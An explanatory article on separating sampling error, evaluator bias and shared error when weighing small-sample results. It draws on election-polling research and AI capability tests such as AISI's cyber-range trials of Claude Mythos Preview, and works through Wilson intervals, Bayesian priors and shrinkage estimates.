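# Weighing a small-sample evaluation against its evaluator's track record

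## What can make an evaluator's result wrong?

An evaluation measures a limited number of cases to learn something about all cases of the same kind. A polling firm interviews 800 voters to estimate how millions will vote. A testing institute gives an artificial intelligence (AI) model a few dozen tasks to estimate how often the model would succeed at such tasks in general. The *evaluator* produces the result, and the *assessor* has to decide what to believe after seeing it. The assessor often has both the new result and some knowledge of how the evaluator's earlier results turned out.

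In an invented example, a testing institute runs an AI model ten times on one task, repairing a faulty computer program, and reports 7 passes. A company that wants to use the model for such repairs has to decide whether 70% is about right. The institute has published five results of this kind before, each from 200 trials. Each time, somebody later established the model's true pass rate by running it many thousands of times, a check that is rarely available in AI testing. Those pass rates are the *ground truth*, the independently established answer against which anyone can score a result. The five results, each paired with its ground truth, are the institute's *track record*. Its errors were +6, +2, +9, −1 and +4 percentage points, an average of +4.

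The company may be right to read the new 70% as 66%, but that adjustment is uncertain. Ten trials of the same model could easily have produced 6 or 8 passes, five past errors are a small sample, and this time a problem may have affected every institute that tests the model.

### The error equation

Four quantities add up to the published figure:

**result = truth + evaluator bias + shared error + sampling error**

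If the model's true pass rate is 60%, an evaluator bias of +4 points, a shared error of +3 and a sampling error of +3 would give the reported 70%. Many other combinations would give the same result, and the company sees only the sum. The error terms behave differently, which helps in telling them apart.

| Term | Does a larger sample reduce it? | Does averaging over evaluators reduce it? | Can a track record reveal it? |
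|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Yes | Yes | No, it is new each time |
| Evaluator bias | No | Only where biases point in different directions | Yes, given enough results |
| Shared error | No | No | Its usual size, but not its next direction |

*Sampling error* is the difference between the result and the truth that arises because the evaluator observed only some of the possible cases. A model with a true pass rate of 60% will, by chance, score 7 or better on about 38% of ten-trial tests. The typical size of this error, called the *standard error*, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a pass rate *p* measured on *n* independent trials. That is about 14 percentage points for 7 passes in 10 and 1.8 points for a poll of 800 evenly divided voters. Quadrupling the number of trials halves the standard error. Averaging over several evaluators also reduces it, because ten polls of 800 people contain 8,000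 answers.

A *95% interval* is a range calculated by a method that would capture the truth in 95 of 100 repetitions if sampling error were the only error. The usual interval is the result plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the 800 voters, that is ±3.5 points, which *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues) cites as a typical margin for published polls.

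The proviso matters a great deal when the evaluator has a bias. *Evaluator bias* is the average signed difference between one evaluator's results and the truth. In the invented case, the institute might count a repair as a pass whenever the program runs again, even if the fault remains. The resulting bias would be the same over 10,000 trials as over 10. Suppose a polling firm's results run 3.5 points high. With 800 respondents, its 95% interval contains the truth only about half the time. With 80,000 respondents, the interval shrinks to ±0.35 points and almost never contains the truth, even though the larger poll looks more trustworthy. A reader commenting on the blog post *Survey Statistics* similarly observed that small, carefully designed surveys of randomly selected people tend to have less total error than very large surveys of volunteers.

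Where does bias come from? For polls, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues list four sources besides sampling:

- frame error, when the list from which a firm draws its sample does not match the population (a telephone poll misses people without telephones);
- nonresponse error, when the people who decline to answer differ from those who do;
- measurement error, when the wording or order of the questions changes the answers;
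- specification error, when respondents understand a question differently from the way the firm meant it.

Some sources of polling error affect a single firm, and others affect the whole industry. *Preelectoral Polls Variability*, a study of Italian elections by De Stefano, Pauli and Torelli, treats question wording as essentially specific to each pollster and nonresponse as affecting all pollsters in much the same way. But pollsters correct for nonresponse by different methods, which they seldom disclose in detail, so even this shared problem leads to different biases.

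*Shared error* is an error that most evaluators make in the same direction at once. In polling, it can come from how firms treat undecided voters. Bon, Ballard and Baffour (2017), in *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations*, describe the common practice of dividing undecided respondents between the two leading candidates by a fixed rule, often half and half. If 5% of voters are undecided and four in five of them end up with the same candidate, every firm that split them evenly misses the margin by 3 points in the same direction, however many people it interviewed.

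In the American midterm elections of November 2026, for example, polls understated the Democratic margin in 26 of the 27 races for governor and senator in the table in Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026). Strength In Numbers (2026), a newsletter that also commissions polls, attributes most of the error to likely-voter models, the rules firms use to decide which respondents will vote. That early analysis came out ten days after the vote, when pollsters were still arguing over the cause. Whatever the cause, averaging the polls could not have removed the error because, as Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out, shared error "persists unchanged" however many surveys go into the average.

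A track record shows how large shared errors have tended to be, which is a good reason to widen an interval, but the next shared error can be in either direction. According to Strength In Numbers, 2026 was the first year since 2012 in which the polls underestimated Democrats overall. An assessor who shifted every 2026 poll toward the Republicans, based on the years between, would have increased the error.

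Bias and shared error can overlap, and an assessor who defines them carelessly will count the same error twice. An evaluator's bias is its average error against the truth, so it already includes any constant error that all evaluators share year after year. The shared-error term then covers only what the particular occasion adds. The equation also has no term for a mishap that affects only one test, such as a misconfigured machine or an unusual day for telephone interviews. Such mishaps scatter the results much as sampling error does, but a larger sample does not reduce them.

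Statisticians combine random and systematic error in the *mean square error*, which is the variance (the standard error squared) plus the square of the systematic error. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) proposes basing published margins on this quantity, because pollsters' usual margins include only sampling error. A poll of 800 people with a standard error of 1.8 points and a systematic error of 2 points has a typical total error of √(1.8² + 2²), or 2.7 points. Interviewing 3,200 people would reduce that to 2.2 points, but more interviews can't reduce it below the systematic error of 2 points.

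### Bias and house effect

People compare an evaluator with other evaluators far more often than they score it against the truth, because they can do so without knowing the truth. An evaluator's *house effect* is the average signed difference between its results and those of others measuring the same thing. It can differ completely from the evaluator's bias.

Comparing evaluators with one another cannot reveal an error that they all make. If two evaluators measure the same thing at the same time, subtracting one result from the other in the equation cancels both the true value and the shared error. This leaves the difference between the two evaluators' individual biases, plus sampling error that averages out over many comparisons.

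An assessor who relies on house effects can end up distrusting the only accurate evaluator. Suppose five institutes test the same long series of models, whose true pass rates average 50%. Four use the same lenient marking scheme and report 56% on average. The fifth checks every repair by hand and reports 50%, so its bias is zero, but its house effect is −6 points, by far the largest of the five. Each lenient institute has a bias of +6 points but a house effect of only +1.5, because the other four evaluators average 54.5%.

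ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), an international standard, defines *laboratory bias* against an accepted reference value and the *laboratory component of bias* against the overall average of the laboratories. The difference between the two is the bias of the measurement method, which everyone who uses the method shares. Where nothing better exists, the standard also permits the mean of a set of measurements as the reference value. If an evaluator is scored against such a mean, its reported bias is actually a house effect.

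Pollsters and forecasters face the same difficulty, and they differ over which baseline to measure a firm's bias against. HuffPost's *House Effects for All National Polls* used the mean of all pollsters, but warned that it might not be the most accurate baseline and that readers would have to wait for the election to find out. *Which polls are biased toward Harris or Trump?*, a post in forecaster Nate Silver's newsletter, describes a model that uses highly rated nonpartisan firms as the baseline. The model converts a one-point Republican lead from the firm Rasmussen into roughly a two-point Democratic lead. Both methods make results from different firms easier to compare, but they don't bring the results closer to the truth if the baseline itself is off.

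In elections, polls that differ from the rest have sometimes been closer to the result. HuffPost found that Republican pollsters in the 2014 midterms leaned Republican relative to other firms, as they had in earlier years, but still underpredicted the Republican vote. In 2026, the final Strength In Numbers poll put Democrats 12 points ahead in the national House vote, while polls in general had them about 9 ahead. The count was heading for about 14, so the Strength In Numbers poll was closer, though one poll is too little to establish a house effect.

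A house effect can come from a pollster's methods rather than a political motive. *How pollsters affect poll results* (2008) gives the example of Democracy Corps, whose polls were one point less favourable to Barack Obama than the trend because the firm interviewed likely voters, who usually lean slightly more Republican than all registered voters. *Estimated house effects* (2020), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, attributes most such differences to how firms collect and adjust their data. It adds that the estimates are very noisy when a firm has published only a few polls, and that a firm with a small house effect is not necessarily a better pollster.

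### What the assessor believed beforehand

The error terms describe the result, but the assessor also has beliefs, which statisticians express as probabilities. The *prior* is what the assessor believes before considering the new result, and the *posterior* is what they believe afterwards.

In a simplified version of the company's problem, the model is either good, with a true pass rate of 80%, or mediocre, with a true pass rate of 50%. A good model scores exactly 7 out of 10 in 20.1% of tests and a mediocre one in 11.7%. If the company began by thinking the two equally likely, its prior for "good" was 50% and its posterior is 20.1/(20.1 + 11.7), or 63%. A more sceptical company that began at 20% ends at 30%. Neither company learns very much from the result, and both calculations assume that the institute's count is free of bias and shared error. A company that thinks the institute marks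 generously should raise its estimate less.

### Why polling is the model case

To measure these errors, researchers need many results from many evaluators, along with the true answers. They seldom have both, since people usually commission a survey because nobody knows the answer. Election polling is an exception, because many firms measure the same thing within the same few weeks and officials count the votes soon afterwards. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared 4,221 polls with the outcomes of 608 American state-level elections held between 1998 and 2014, and found errors about twice as large as most published margins implied.

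Even a good model of the polls can't separate the true vote share from the bias common to all pollsters without outside information, such as the vote count. De Stefano and colleagues estimate house effects from the polls alone, so their equation has to treat the two as a single quantity.

The vote count is still an imperfect check, because a poll measures opinion on the day of the interviews and voters can change their minds before they vote. Tierney and Volfovsky (2024), in *Bias and excess variance in election polling*, show that methods that ignore this movement, or assume it follows a straight line, can mistake a real change of opinion for a polling error. They treat opinion as changing unobserved from day to day, and the election as a single "peek" at it. They add that such peeks rarely if ever occur in other applied fields.

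## How much can a small sample show by itself?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs AI models against *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had completed a range called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, it tested a newer checkpoint, or version, of the same model, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Sampling error alone could account for much of this doubling in the observed success rate, even if the test is free of bias and shared error.

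The *Wilson interval* is a 95% interval suited to small counts. It contains every true success rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the candidate true rate, not from the observed one. For an observed rate *p̂* in *n* attempts, with *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

**( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )**

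For 3 of 10, the interval runs from 11% to 60%, so the April result is compatible with a model that completes the range once in nine attempts and with one that completes it three times in five. For 6 of 10, the interval runs from 31% to 83%. The two intervals overlap a good deal, but overlap is not a proper test of whether two rates differ.

*Fisher's exact test* is one such test. The two checkpoints together had 9 successes in 20 attempts. If they were equally capable, chance alone would divide those successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6, in either direction, 37% of the time (*p* = 0.37). The results would therefore be unsurprising if the checkpoints were equally capable, and just as unsurprising if they were quite different. An interval for the difference, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 12 points worse to 60 points better. Also, *p* = 0.37 does not mean there is a 37%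 probability that the checkpoints are equally capable.

With ten attempts per checkpoint, only a very large difference could have been statistically significant. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes, against the older one's 3, to get a p-value below the customary 0.05; 8 would have given *p* = 0.07. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 50 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05.

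### Why the usual intervals are too narrow

Most published error bars use the simpler formula from the previous section, the result plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It depends on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. For 3 of 10, the formula gives 2% to 58%, which is not far from the Wilson interval, but such intervals perform poorly over many tests.

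The formula takes its standard error from the observed rate, so an unlucky result also produces too small a standard error. Suppose a model's true rate is 30% and it succeeds only once in ten attempts. The formula gives an interval of −9% to 29%, which includes impossible values and excludes the true rate. If the model fails all ten attempts, the interval shrinks to the single value 0%. Across repeated ten-attempt tests of this model, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate 84% of the time. For a model with a true rate of 10%, the figure is 65%. The Wilson interval contains the true rate 92% and 93% of the time in the same two cases.

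The *bootstrap* is a popular alternative that doesn't assume a bell curve. An analyst draws ten outcomes at random from the ten observed, allowing repeats, and records their average. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages forms the interval. But the draws can contain only outcomes the evaluator observed. If all ten were failures, every draw contains only failures, and the interval is again exactly 0%. If the results were mixed, the draws vary only as much as the observed rate implies, so the bootstrap has the same faulty standard error.

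Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulations to measure how often different kinds of interval contain the true success rate, a proportion called *coverage*. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 artificial tests for each rate at sample sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the central limit theorem had only 92.5% coverage. Bootstrap intervals also fell short, while Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones came close to their nominal coverage at every size.

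In September 2026, Arawjo published a larger set of simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. He used them to choose the default methods for evalstats, a free software package that analyses AI evaluations and corrects the scores AI judges assign. For pass-or-fail tests, he fixed twelve true pass rates between 2% and 98% and simulated 2,000 tests for each combination of pass rate and sample size. He then repeated the exercise with real data, drawing small samples from large benchmark results and treating the full benchmark score as the truth.

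| Coverage of nominal 95% intervals | Simulated, 15 items | Simulated, 100 items | Real data, 15 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Bootstrap | 69% | 91% | 86% |
| Normal approximation | 69% | 91% | 85% |

The 69% partly reflects the design, because seven of the twelve pass rates were at most 10% or at least 90%, where the usual methods do worst. A model with a true pass rate of 2% fails all 15 items in about three out of four tests. The real-data figures are probably a better guide to ordinary benchmarks, but success is often rare in tests of dangerous capabilities, and the harsher figures apply there. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for any evaluation with fewer than 100 items.

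### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian analysis replaces the interval with a posterior distribution for the success rate. The usual prior is a *Beta distribution*, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which acts like *a* earlier successes and *b* earlier failures. After *s* new successes and *f* new failures, the *Beta-binomial update* gives the posterior Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *f*), whose mean is (*a* + *s*)/(*a* + *b* + *s* + *f*).

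Under a *flat prior*, Beta(1, 1), every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. A hypothetical sceptic who expects a rate of about 10%, and gives that expectation the weight of ten attempts, has the prior Beta(1, 9). Each column of the table starts again from the original prior.

| Prior | Posterior mean and 95% interval after 3 of 10 | After 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 33% (11% to 61%) | 58% (31% to 83%) |
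| Sceptical, Beta(1, 9) | 20% (6% to 40%) | 35% (16% to 57%) |

With the flat prior, the intervals almost match Wilson's. The sceptic's estimate of 20% is halfway between the expected 10% and the observed 30%, because the prior and the data each count as ten attempts. The sceptic's intervals are also narrower, entirely because of the prior.

Posteriors also give the probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate, which is 90% with a flat prior for each checkpoint. This is compatible with the *p* = 0.37 from Fisher's test on the same 20 attempts. As Bowyer and colleagues explain, Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian comparison with very conservative priors. Here, those priors amount to adding one imaginary success for the older checkpoint and one imaginary failure for the newer. They give an 18% probability that the newer checkpoint is worse, which is half of Fisher's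 *p*-value, compared with 10% under flat priors. The 90% is somewhat generous because separate flat priors treat the checkpoints as unrelated. An assessor who expects successive versions of a model to perform alike would get a lower figure.

Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors throughout, arguing that reliable prior information is seldom available and that a subjective choice can introduce bias. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, compared priors of several strengths. Their program predicts whether an AI system will succeed on a benchmark from at most 31 of its results there. It gives a prior mean *m* the weight of two observations, so after *s* successes in *n* results its estimate is (2*m* + *s*)/(2 + *n*). After 3 successes in 10 results, prior means as far apart as 10% and 90% give estimates of 27% and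 40%.

On 79 pairings of a system with a benchmark, a weight of two gave better predictions than weights of 8 or 32. Its average squared prediction error across several sample sizes was 0.200, compared with 0.229 for a weight of 32. More surprisingly, the prior mean that Ergun and colleagues calculated from 17.7 million public test results did no better on average than the flat prior's 50%. They had tuned the program on these same 79 pairings and did not check the coverage of its intervals, so the comparison supports weak priors but does not show how far to trust the intervals.

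An assessor who can't settle on one prior can use several. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, criticise methods that don't let users include what they already know, but accept that any single informative prior can be disputed. They therefore use a set of priors and report the range of posteriors. With the two priors in the table, the estimate after 3 of 10 would be between 20% and 33%, before allowing for sampling error.

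### Ten attempts at one task

All these intervals estimate the rate at which the model completes this particular range. A company worried about its own network wants to know how the model would do against networks in general, but ten attempts at one task can't show how much success varies from task to task.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose an evaluator picks *J* tasks at random and makes *m* attempts at each. The variance of the average score, as an estimate of the average over all such tasks, is

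**τ²/*J* + *w*/(*Jm*)**

where τ is the standard deviation of the true success rates across tasks and *w* is the average variance of a single attempt. Extra attempts shrink only the term with *w*. In an invented case, true rates average 50% across tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points. Ten attempts at one task then give a standard error of 33 points, and a thousand attempts at that task still leave 30. One attempt at each of ten tasks gives 16 points.

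AISI also had a second range, a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower. According to The Decoder, the newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it, including the previous version of Mythos. That previous version therefore had an observed success rate of 30% on one network and no successes on the other. The newer checkpoint's results of 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 might suggest that the second range is harder, but the counts are the same as in the comparison between checkpoints, so the *p*-value is again 0.37. Two tasks are also far too few to estimate how much success rates vary between tasks.

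The same problem appears in milder form whenever test items are related. Survey statisticians measure it with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of items from each source and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between sources. The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. If ρ is 0, every item counts separately, and if ρ is 1, all the items from one source count as a single item. In the invented case above, ρ is 0.36, so ten attempts at one task give as much information as about 2.4 attempts at different tasks.

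In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect on real evaluation results. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants. When Qiu scored a model on 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. With 100 problems from only 10 templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. A typical ρ was 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7, so these 100 problems were about as informative as 13 unrelated ones. An analyst who ignored the templates would report a confidence interval of the same width in both cases, but in the second case it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

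Some shared sources matter less. SWE-bench Verified consists of software repair tasks from 12 code repositories, and results on tasks from the same repository were only weakly correlated (ρ around 0.04). Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

One way to correct for the relatedness afterwards, using the same results, is to apply the bootstrap to whole sources instead of single items. In Qiu's tests, its coverage was 85% with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and zero with one, since a single source leaves nothing to resample. Widening the ordinary interval with a ρ estimated from other data restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for simple pass rates. The information about spread had to come from outside the sample, as it would for AISI's ten attempts.

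### Pooling across tasks

When an evaluator has run many tasks, a *hierarchical model* can analyze them together. It gives each task its own success rate, assumes that these rates come from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution from the results. The estimate for a task with few attempts then also draws on results from the other tasks.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) uses such a statistical model to separate chance variation between attempts at one task from real differences between tasks. The paper applies it to 30 problems from a mathematics competition, with five attempts at each, to estimate quantities such as the probability that a tested model would succeed at least once in 60 attempts. For all 20 models tested, the 95% intervals contained the reference values calculated from 80 attempts per problem. The intervals were 25 to 30 points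 wide, despite 150 attempts per model, because 30 problems are a small sample of all possible problems. The reference values came from the same 30 problems, so the check could not show whether the intervals would hold for new problems.

HiBayES, the UK institute's framework, takes a similar approach. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that it fits multilevel models to the nested structure of an evaluation, shares information between related groups of tasks, and starts from priors that contain little information. Simulations by Bowyer and colleagues give some support to this type of model. When questions came in related groups and samples were small, only a Bayesian model that included the groups achieved the right coverage, but the simulated data came from the same model that the method assumed.

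With pooling, the answer can come from the prior while appearing to come from the data. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) compares two artificial models on three tasks. Model B is slightly better on a task with 200 questions, with a true accuracy of 52.5% against 50%, and equal on two much larger tasks. A bootstrap interval for the average difference includes zero, while the paper's hierarchical model correctly ranks B higher. But its priors were worth about 4,000 questions on each task, twenty times the number in the smallest task, and they already put model A at 50% and model B at 52.5%.

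### Fewer than 15 observations

Arawjo's package avoids such dangers at very small sizes by printing no statistics for fewer than 15 items. This cutoff is largely a policy choice. Arawjo writes that the analysis needed a cutoff and calls this one "loosely informed" by the simulations, in which it was hardest at 15 items to control false positives without losing the ability to detect real differences. His appendix recommends the Wilson interval for samples as small as 10. The package relies on that method, which gives 11% to 60% for AISI's 3 of 10, but it would print no statistics for that result.

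The Bayesian methods have no such floor. Bowyer and colleagues tested theirs on as few as three questions and found good coverage. But the test favored their method, because they drew the true rates from the same flat distribution it assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the usual ones. Arawjo ran a harder test with fixed pass rates. Flat-prior intervals contained the true rate 95% of the time on average but only 81% in the worst setting, compared with 91% for Wilson intervals. For example, with ten attempts and a true rate of 2%, a single success puts the whole flat-prior interval above the true rate.

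Arawjo also disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about how to compare models that have answered the same questions, preferring an older formula, the Bonett–Price interval, to their Bayesian method. The older formula had worst-case coverage of 92%, against 89% for the Bayesian method, and produced fewer false positives. Average coverage was over 97% for both, so the choice makes little practical difference. Neither result applies directly to AISI's checkpoints, because their attempts were not paired item by item, and Arawjo has not yet validated the package's intervals for unpaired comparisons.

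For a single count of 3 in 10, the Wilson and flat-prior intervals are nearly the same, and the dispute is over whether to publish such a wide interval. That depends on the decision it will inform. An interval of 11% to 60% is of little use for judging whether the model succeeds more often than a rival, but the first success was enough to show that the model can complete the range.

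## How can an evaluator's bias be told apart from luck?

Before using a track record, an assessor has to decide how to score it. The invented institute that tested the bug-fixing model had past errors of +6, +2, +9, −1 and +4 points. Suppose a second institute had errors of +5, −5, +6, −6 and 0. Both missed by an average of 4.4 points, ignoring direction.

The average *absolute error* measures accuracy, while the average *signed error* estimates bias. The first institute's signed errors average +4 and the second's average zero. An assessor can correct for a bias by subtracting it. Subtracting 4 points from each of the first institute's results would have reduced its average miss to 2.8 points, though this figure is optimistic because the correction came from the same five cases. No constant correction would have reduced the second institute's average miss. In its pollster ratings, the election-forecasting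 site FiveThirtyEight gives each polling firm one score for absolute error and another for bias.

Comparing evaluators by their raw average error also favors those with large samples and easy subjects. Sampling alone produces an average absolute error of about 0.8 standard errors, which is 2.0 points for a poll of 400 people and 1.0 point for a poll of 1,600. Suppose one firm polls 400 people at a time and misses by 2.4 points on average, while another polls 1,600 and misses by 2.0. The second firm's polls are closer, but their average error is twice what sampling alone would produce, while the first firm's is 20 percent above what sampling would produce.

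Difficulty is harder to calculate, so raters usually estimate it from how other firms did. The notes to an older edition of *pollster ratings* describe a score, Advanced Plus-Minus, which compares a firm's average error with that of other firms polling the same races. A firm that misses badly may still rate well if the others missed badly too. The score also adjusts for the type of election, the sample size, the number of days until the vote, the closeness of the race and the number of other firms polling it.

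Scoring the record doesn't settle whether the first institute's +4 is bias or luck. Its five errors have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so their average has a standard error of 3.8/√5, or 1.7. With so few cases, a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96. The interval runs from −0.7 to +8.7 points, so zero bias is still possible. The company could narrow it to about +1 to +7 by assuming that sampling error was the only source of scatter in those 200-trial tests, but that assumption is wrong in polling, where researchers can check it.

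### Separating bias from scatter in polls

When ten firms poll the same Senate race, their average miss is mostly shared error, and the spread of the ten results around their average is scatter. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues built a statistical model that separates the two and fitted it to their 4,221 state-level polls, all from the last three weeks of a campaign. They left out undecided voters and supporters of other parties, and measured the Republican share of the rest. For a poll of *n* people taken a time *t* before the election, the model is

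**poll result = *p* + random error**

**logit(*p*) = logit(vote share) + α + β*t***

**variance of the random error = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + excess variance**

The logit of a share *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and using this scale keeps the expected result between 0% and 100%. Each poll has its own sample size and date, while α, β and the excess variance each take one value per race. α is the error that the race's polls would share on election day, and β lets that error grow or shrink steadily as the vote approaches. The excess variance is the variance beyond what simple random sampling would produce.

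Subtracting the vote from the average of a race's polls gives an estimate of their shared error that is partly luck when there are few polls, so it can show bias where there is none. In an earlier version of the paper, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues applied this method to the results perfectly unbiased polls would produce and got an average absolute bias of 0.5 points. Their hierarchical model reduced this false bias to 0.2 points by pulling each race's estimate toward the average of all races, most strongly for races with few polls.

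| Percentage points, except the last row | Senate | Governor | President, by state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error of a poll (root mean square) | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Error expected from random sampling | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Average absolute bias of a race's polls | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Share of nominal 95% intervals containing the result | 73% | 74% | 88% |

Total error was therefore nearly double the sampling error for Senate and governor's races, but only a quarter larger for presidential ones. A 95% margin that covered total error would have been about ±7 points for a typical Senate poll. Andrew Gelman, one of the paper's authors, agreed in the comments on *Survey Statistics* that the factor of two was a convenient summary and that it would be a mistake to treat it as a general rule. For instance, doubling the stated margin of a poll of 10,000 people would leave far too little room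 for bias.

Bias and scatter contribute about equally to the Senate figure. An average absolute bias of 2.1 points corresponds to a root mean square of about 2.6 if the biases follow a bell curve. The earlier version of the paper also put the scatter of Senate polls around their shared average at 2.6 points. Together they give √(2.6² + 2.6²), or 3.7. Much of the excess scatter may come from weighting, the adjustment that makes a sample resemble the electorate, which most firms ignore when they calculate their margins of error. For 21 surveys from 2012 with published weights, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that weighting should have raised the standard error by about 30% on average. A similar increase would raise 2.0 points to 2.6.

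The paper's "election-level bias", a shared error, had no consistent direction and centered on zero across all the races. Its average size also showed no trend, even though response rates fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012. By contrast, a researcher who later applied a similar model to 6,375 Senate polls from 1990 to 2022 reported in the comments on *Survey Statistics* that errors had become smaller but more uniform. If so, averaging many polls now removes a smaller share of the error. Selb, Chen and colleagues have adapted the model to multiparty elections, using 5,240 German polls.

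The model has no term for the individual firm. If one firm always leans two points toward the Republicans, the model counts that lean as part of the excess variance, as though it were random. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues acknowledge that bias and variance can't be perfectly separated, because adding a cause to the model turns some of what looked like variance into bias. Bon and colleagues modeled presidential elections from 2004 to 2016 with a version that adds a term for each of the 39 firms with at least eight polls in the data. Because α already includes the error shared by polls of the same race, a firm's term mostly measures how the firm differs from others polling the same races. The term is therefore closer to a house effect than to a bias relative to the truth.

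### When opinion moves before the vote

Average polling errors were about the same one week before the vote as one month before, so Shirani-Mehr and colleagues thought that late changes of opinion were a minor problem. But an average across hundreds of races can stay stable even when opinion in individual races moves a lot.

Tierney and Volfovsky replaced the straight-line trend with a *random walk*, in which opinion moves by a small unpredictable amount each day and arrives at the actual vote share on election day. A poll's expected result is opinion on the day of the poll plus a constant error for the race. Polls taken long before the vote therefore count for less, especially in races where opinion was volatile.

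In Pennsylvania in 2008, for example, many early polls showed strong Republican support, which later fell. Adding these polls steepens the straight-line model's slope, so the line is lower by election day and implies that the polls understated the Republican. A model with no trend implies that the same polls overstated the Republican. The random-walk model's estimate of the bias barely changes when the early polls are added.

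In 30% of 221 state-level presidential contests, changing how many days of polling the analyst included changed which candidate the straight-line model showed the polls had favored. With the random walk, this happened in 17%. With a window of about three weeks, the straight-line model's errors were roughly 10% more extreme than the random walk's in presidential races and 25% more extreme in Senate races. Its excess margin of error in presidential races was two to three times as large.

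The correction reduces the estimated polling errors, but Tierney and Volfovsky still find that polls overstated Democratic support by about 2 points in the presidential elections of 2016 and 2020. Nobody has an independent measure of the true polling error, so they argue for the random walk because it is flexible and its estimates are stable. A late swing in opinion and a polling error that appears only in the last days would look much the same in either model.

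### Shrinking an evaluator's average error

Judging a single evaluator is difficult for the same reason as analyzing a race with few polls, because the average of a few past errors contains both bias and luck. The *within-evaluator variance* describes how much one evaluator's errors scatter around its own bias. The *between-evaluator variance* describes how much true biases differ across evaluators. We assume for now that the biases in the group average zero.

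The assessor observes an average error over *k* past cases and multiplies it by a factor *Z* between 0 and 1 to estimate the bias. A small *Z* discards real bias and a large one keeps luck:

**expected squared error = (1 − *Z*)² × between-evaluator variance + *Z*² × within-evaluator variance / *k***

Setting the derivative with respect to *Z* to zero gives the best compromise:

***Z* = *k* / (*k* + within-evaluator variance / between-evaluator variance)**

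In an invented example, an evaluator's five past errors average +3 points. The within-evaluator standard deviation is 5 points and the between-evaluator standard deviation is 2, so the ratio of variances is 25/4, or 6.25. *Z* is then 5/(5 + 6.25), or 0.44, and the estimated bias is 0.44 × 3, or +1.3 points. If both kinds of variation follow bell curves, the 95% interval for the bias runs from −1.6 to +4.3, and the probability that the evaluator leans high is 81%.

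Subtracting an evaluator's full average error would typically misjudge its bias by 2.2 points here, compared with 2.0 points for assuming no bias and 1.5 for using the shrunken estimate. With these variances, a full correction is more accurate than no correction only when the record contains at least seven past cases.

Tierney and Volfovsky arrive at the same weight for a related problem, estimating the error shared by several polls of one race. They model opinion as a random walk, which adds its movement to the variance in the formula. Suppose that races differ in their shared error by 2 points, that very large polls scatter by 2 points, and that opinion typically moves 0.3 points a day. A single poll has a weight of 49% if taken the day before the vote and 24% if taken 100 days before.

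An assessor can't measure the between-evaluator variance directly, because luck makes evaluators look more different than they are. The variance of evaluators' average errors is the between-evaluator variance plus the within-evaluator variance divided by *k*, the number of past cases per evaluator. Suppose 20 institutes have five past cases each, and their average errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, or a variance of 9. If the within-evaluator variance is 25, luck accounts for 25/5 = 5 of the 9, leaving a between-evaluator variance of 4. If the variance of the averages were only 5, luck would explain all the differences and *Z* would be zero.

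The result depends heavily on the estimated standard deviation between evaluators. If it were 1 point instead of 2, the example's +3 would shrink to +0.5. If it were 4 points, the +3 would shrink only to +2.3.

The choice of group also affects the estimate. If biases in the group average *m*, the estimate moves toward *m* instead of zero and becomes *m* + *Z* × (average error − *m*). Suppose that firms working for one party lean 2 points toward it on average. A firm in that group whose five errors average +3 would have an estimated bias of +2.4, compared with +1.3 in a group whose biases average zero. The data behind FiveThirtyEight's scores include the percentage of each firm's polls that were partisan, which would help an assessor choose the group.

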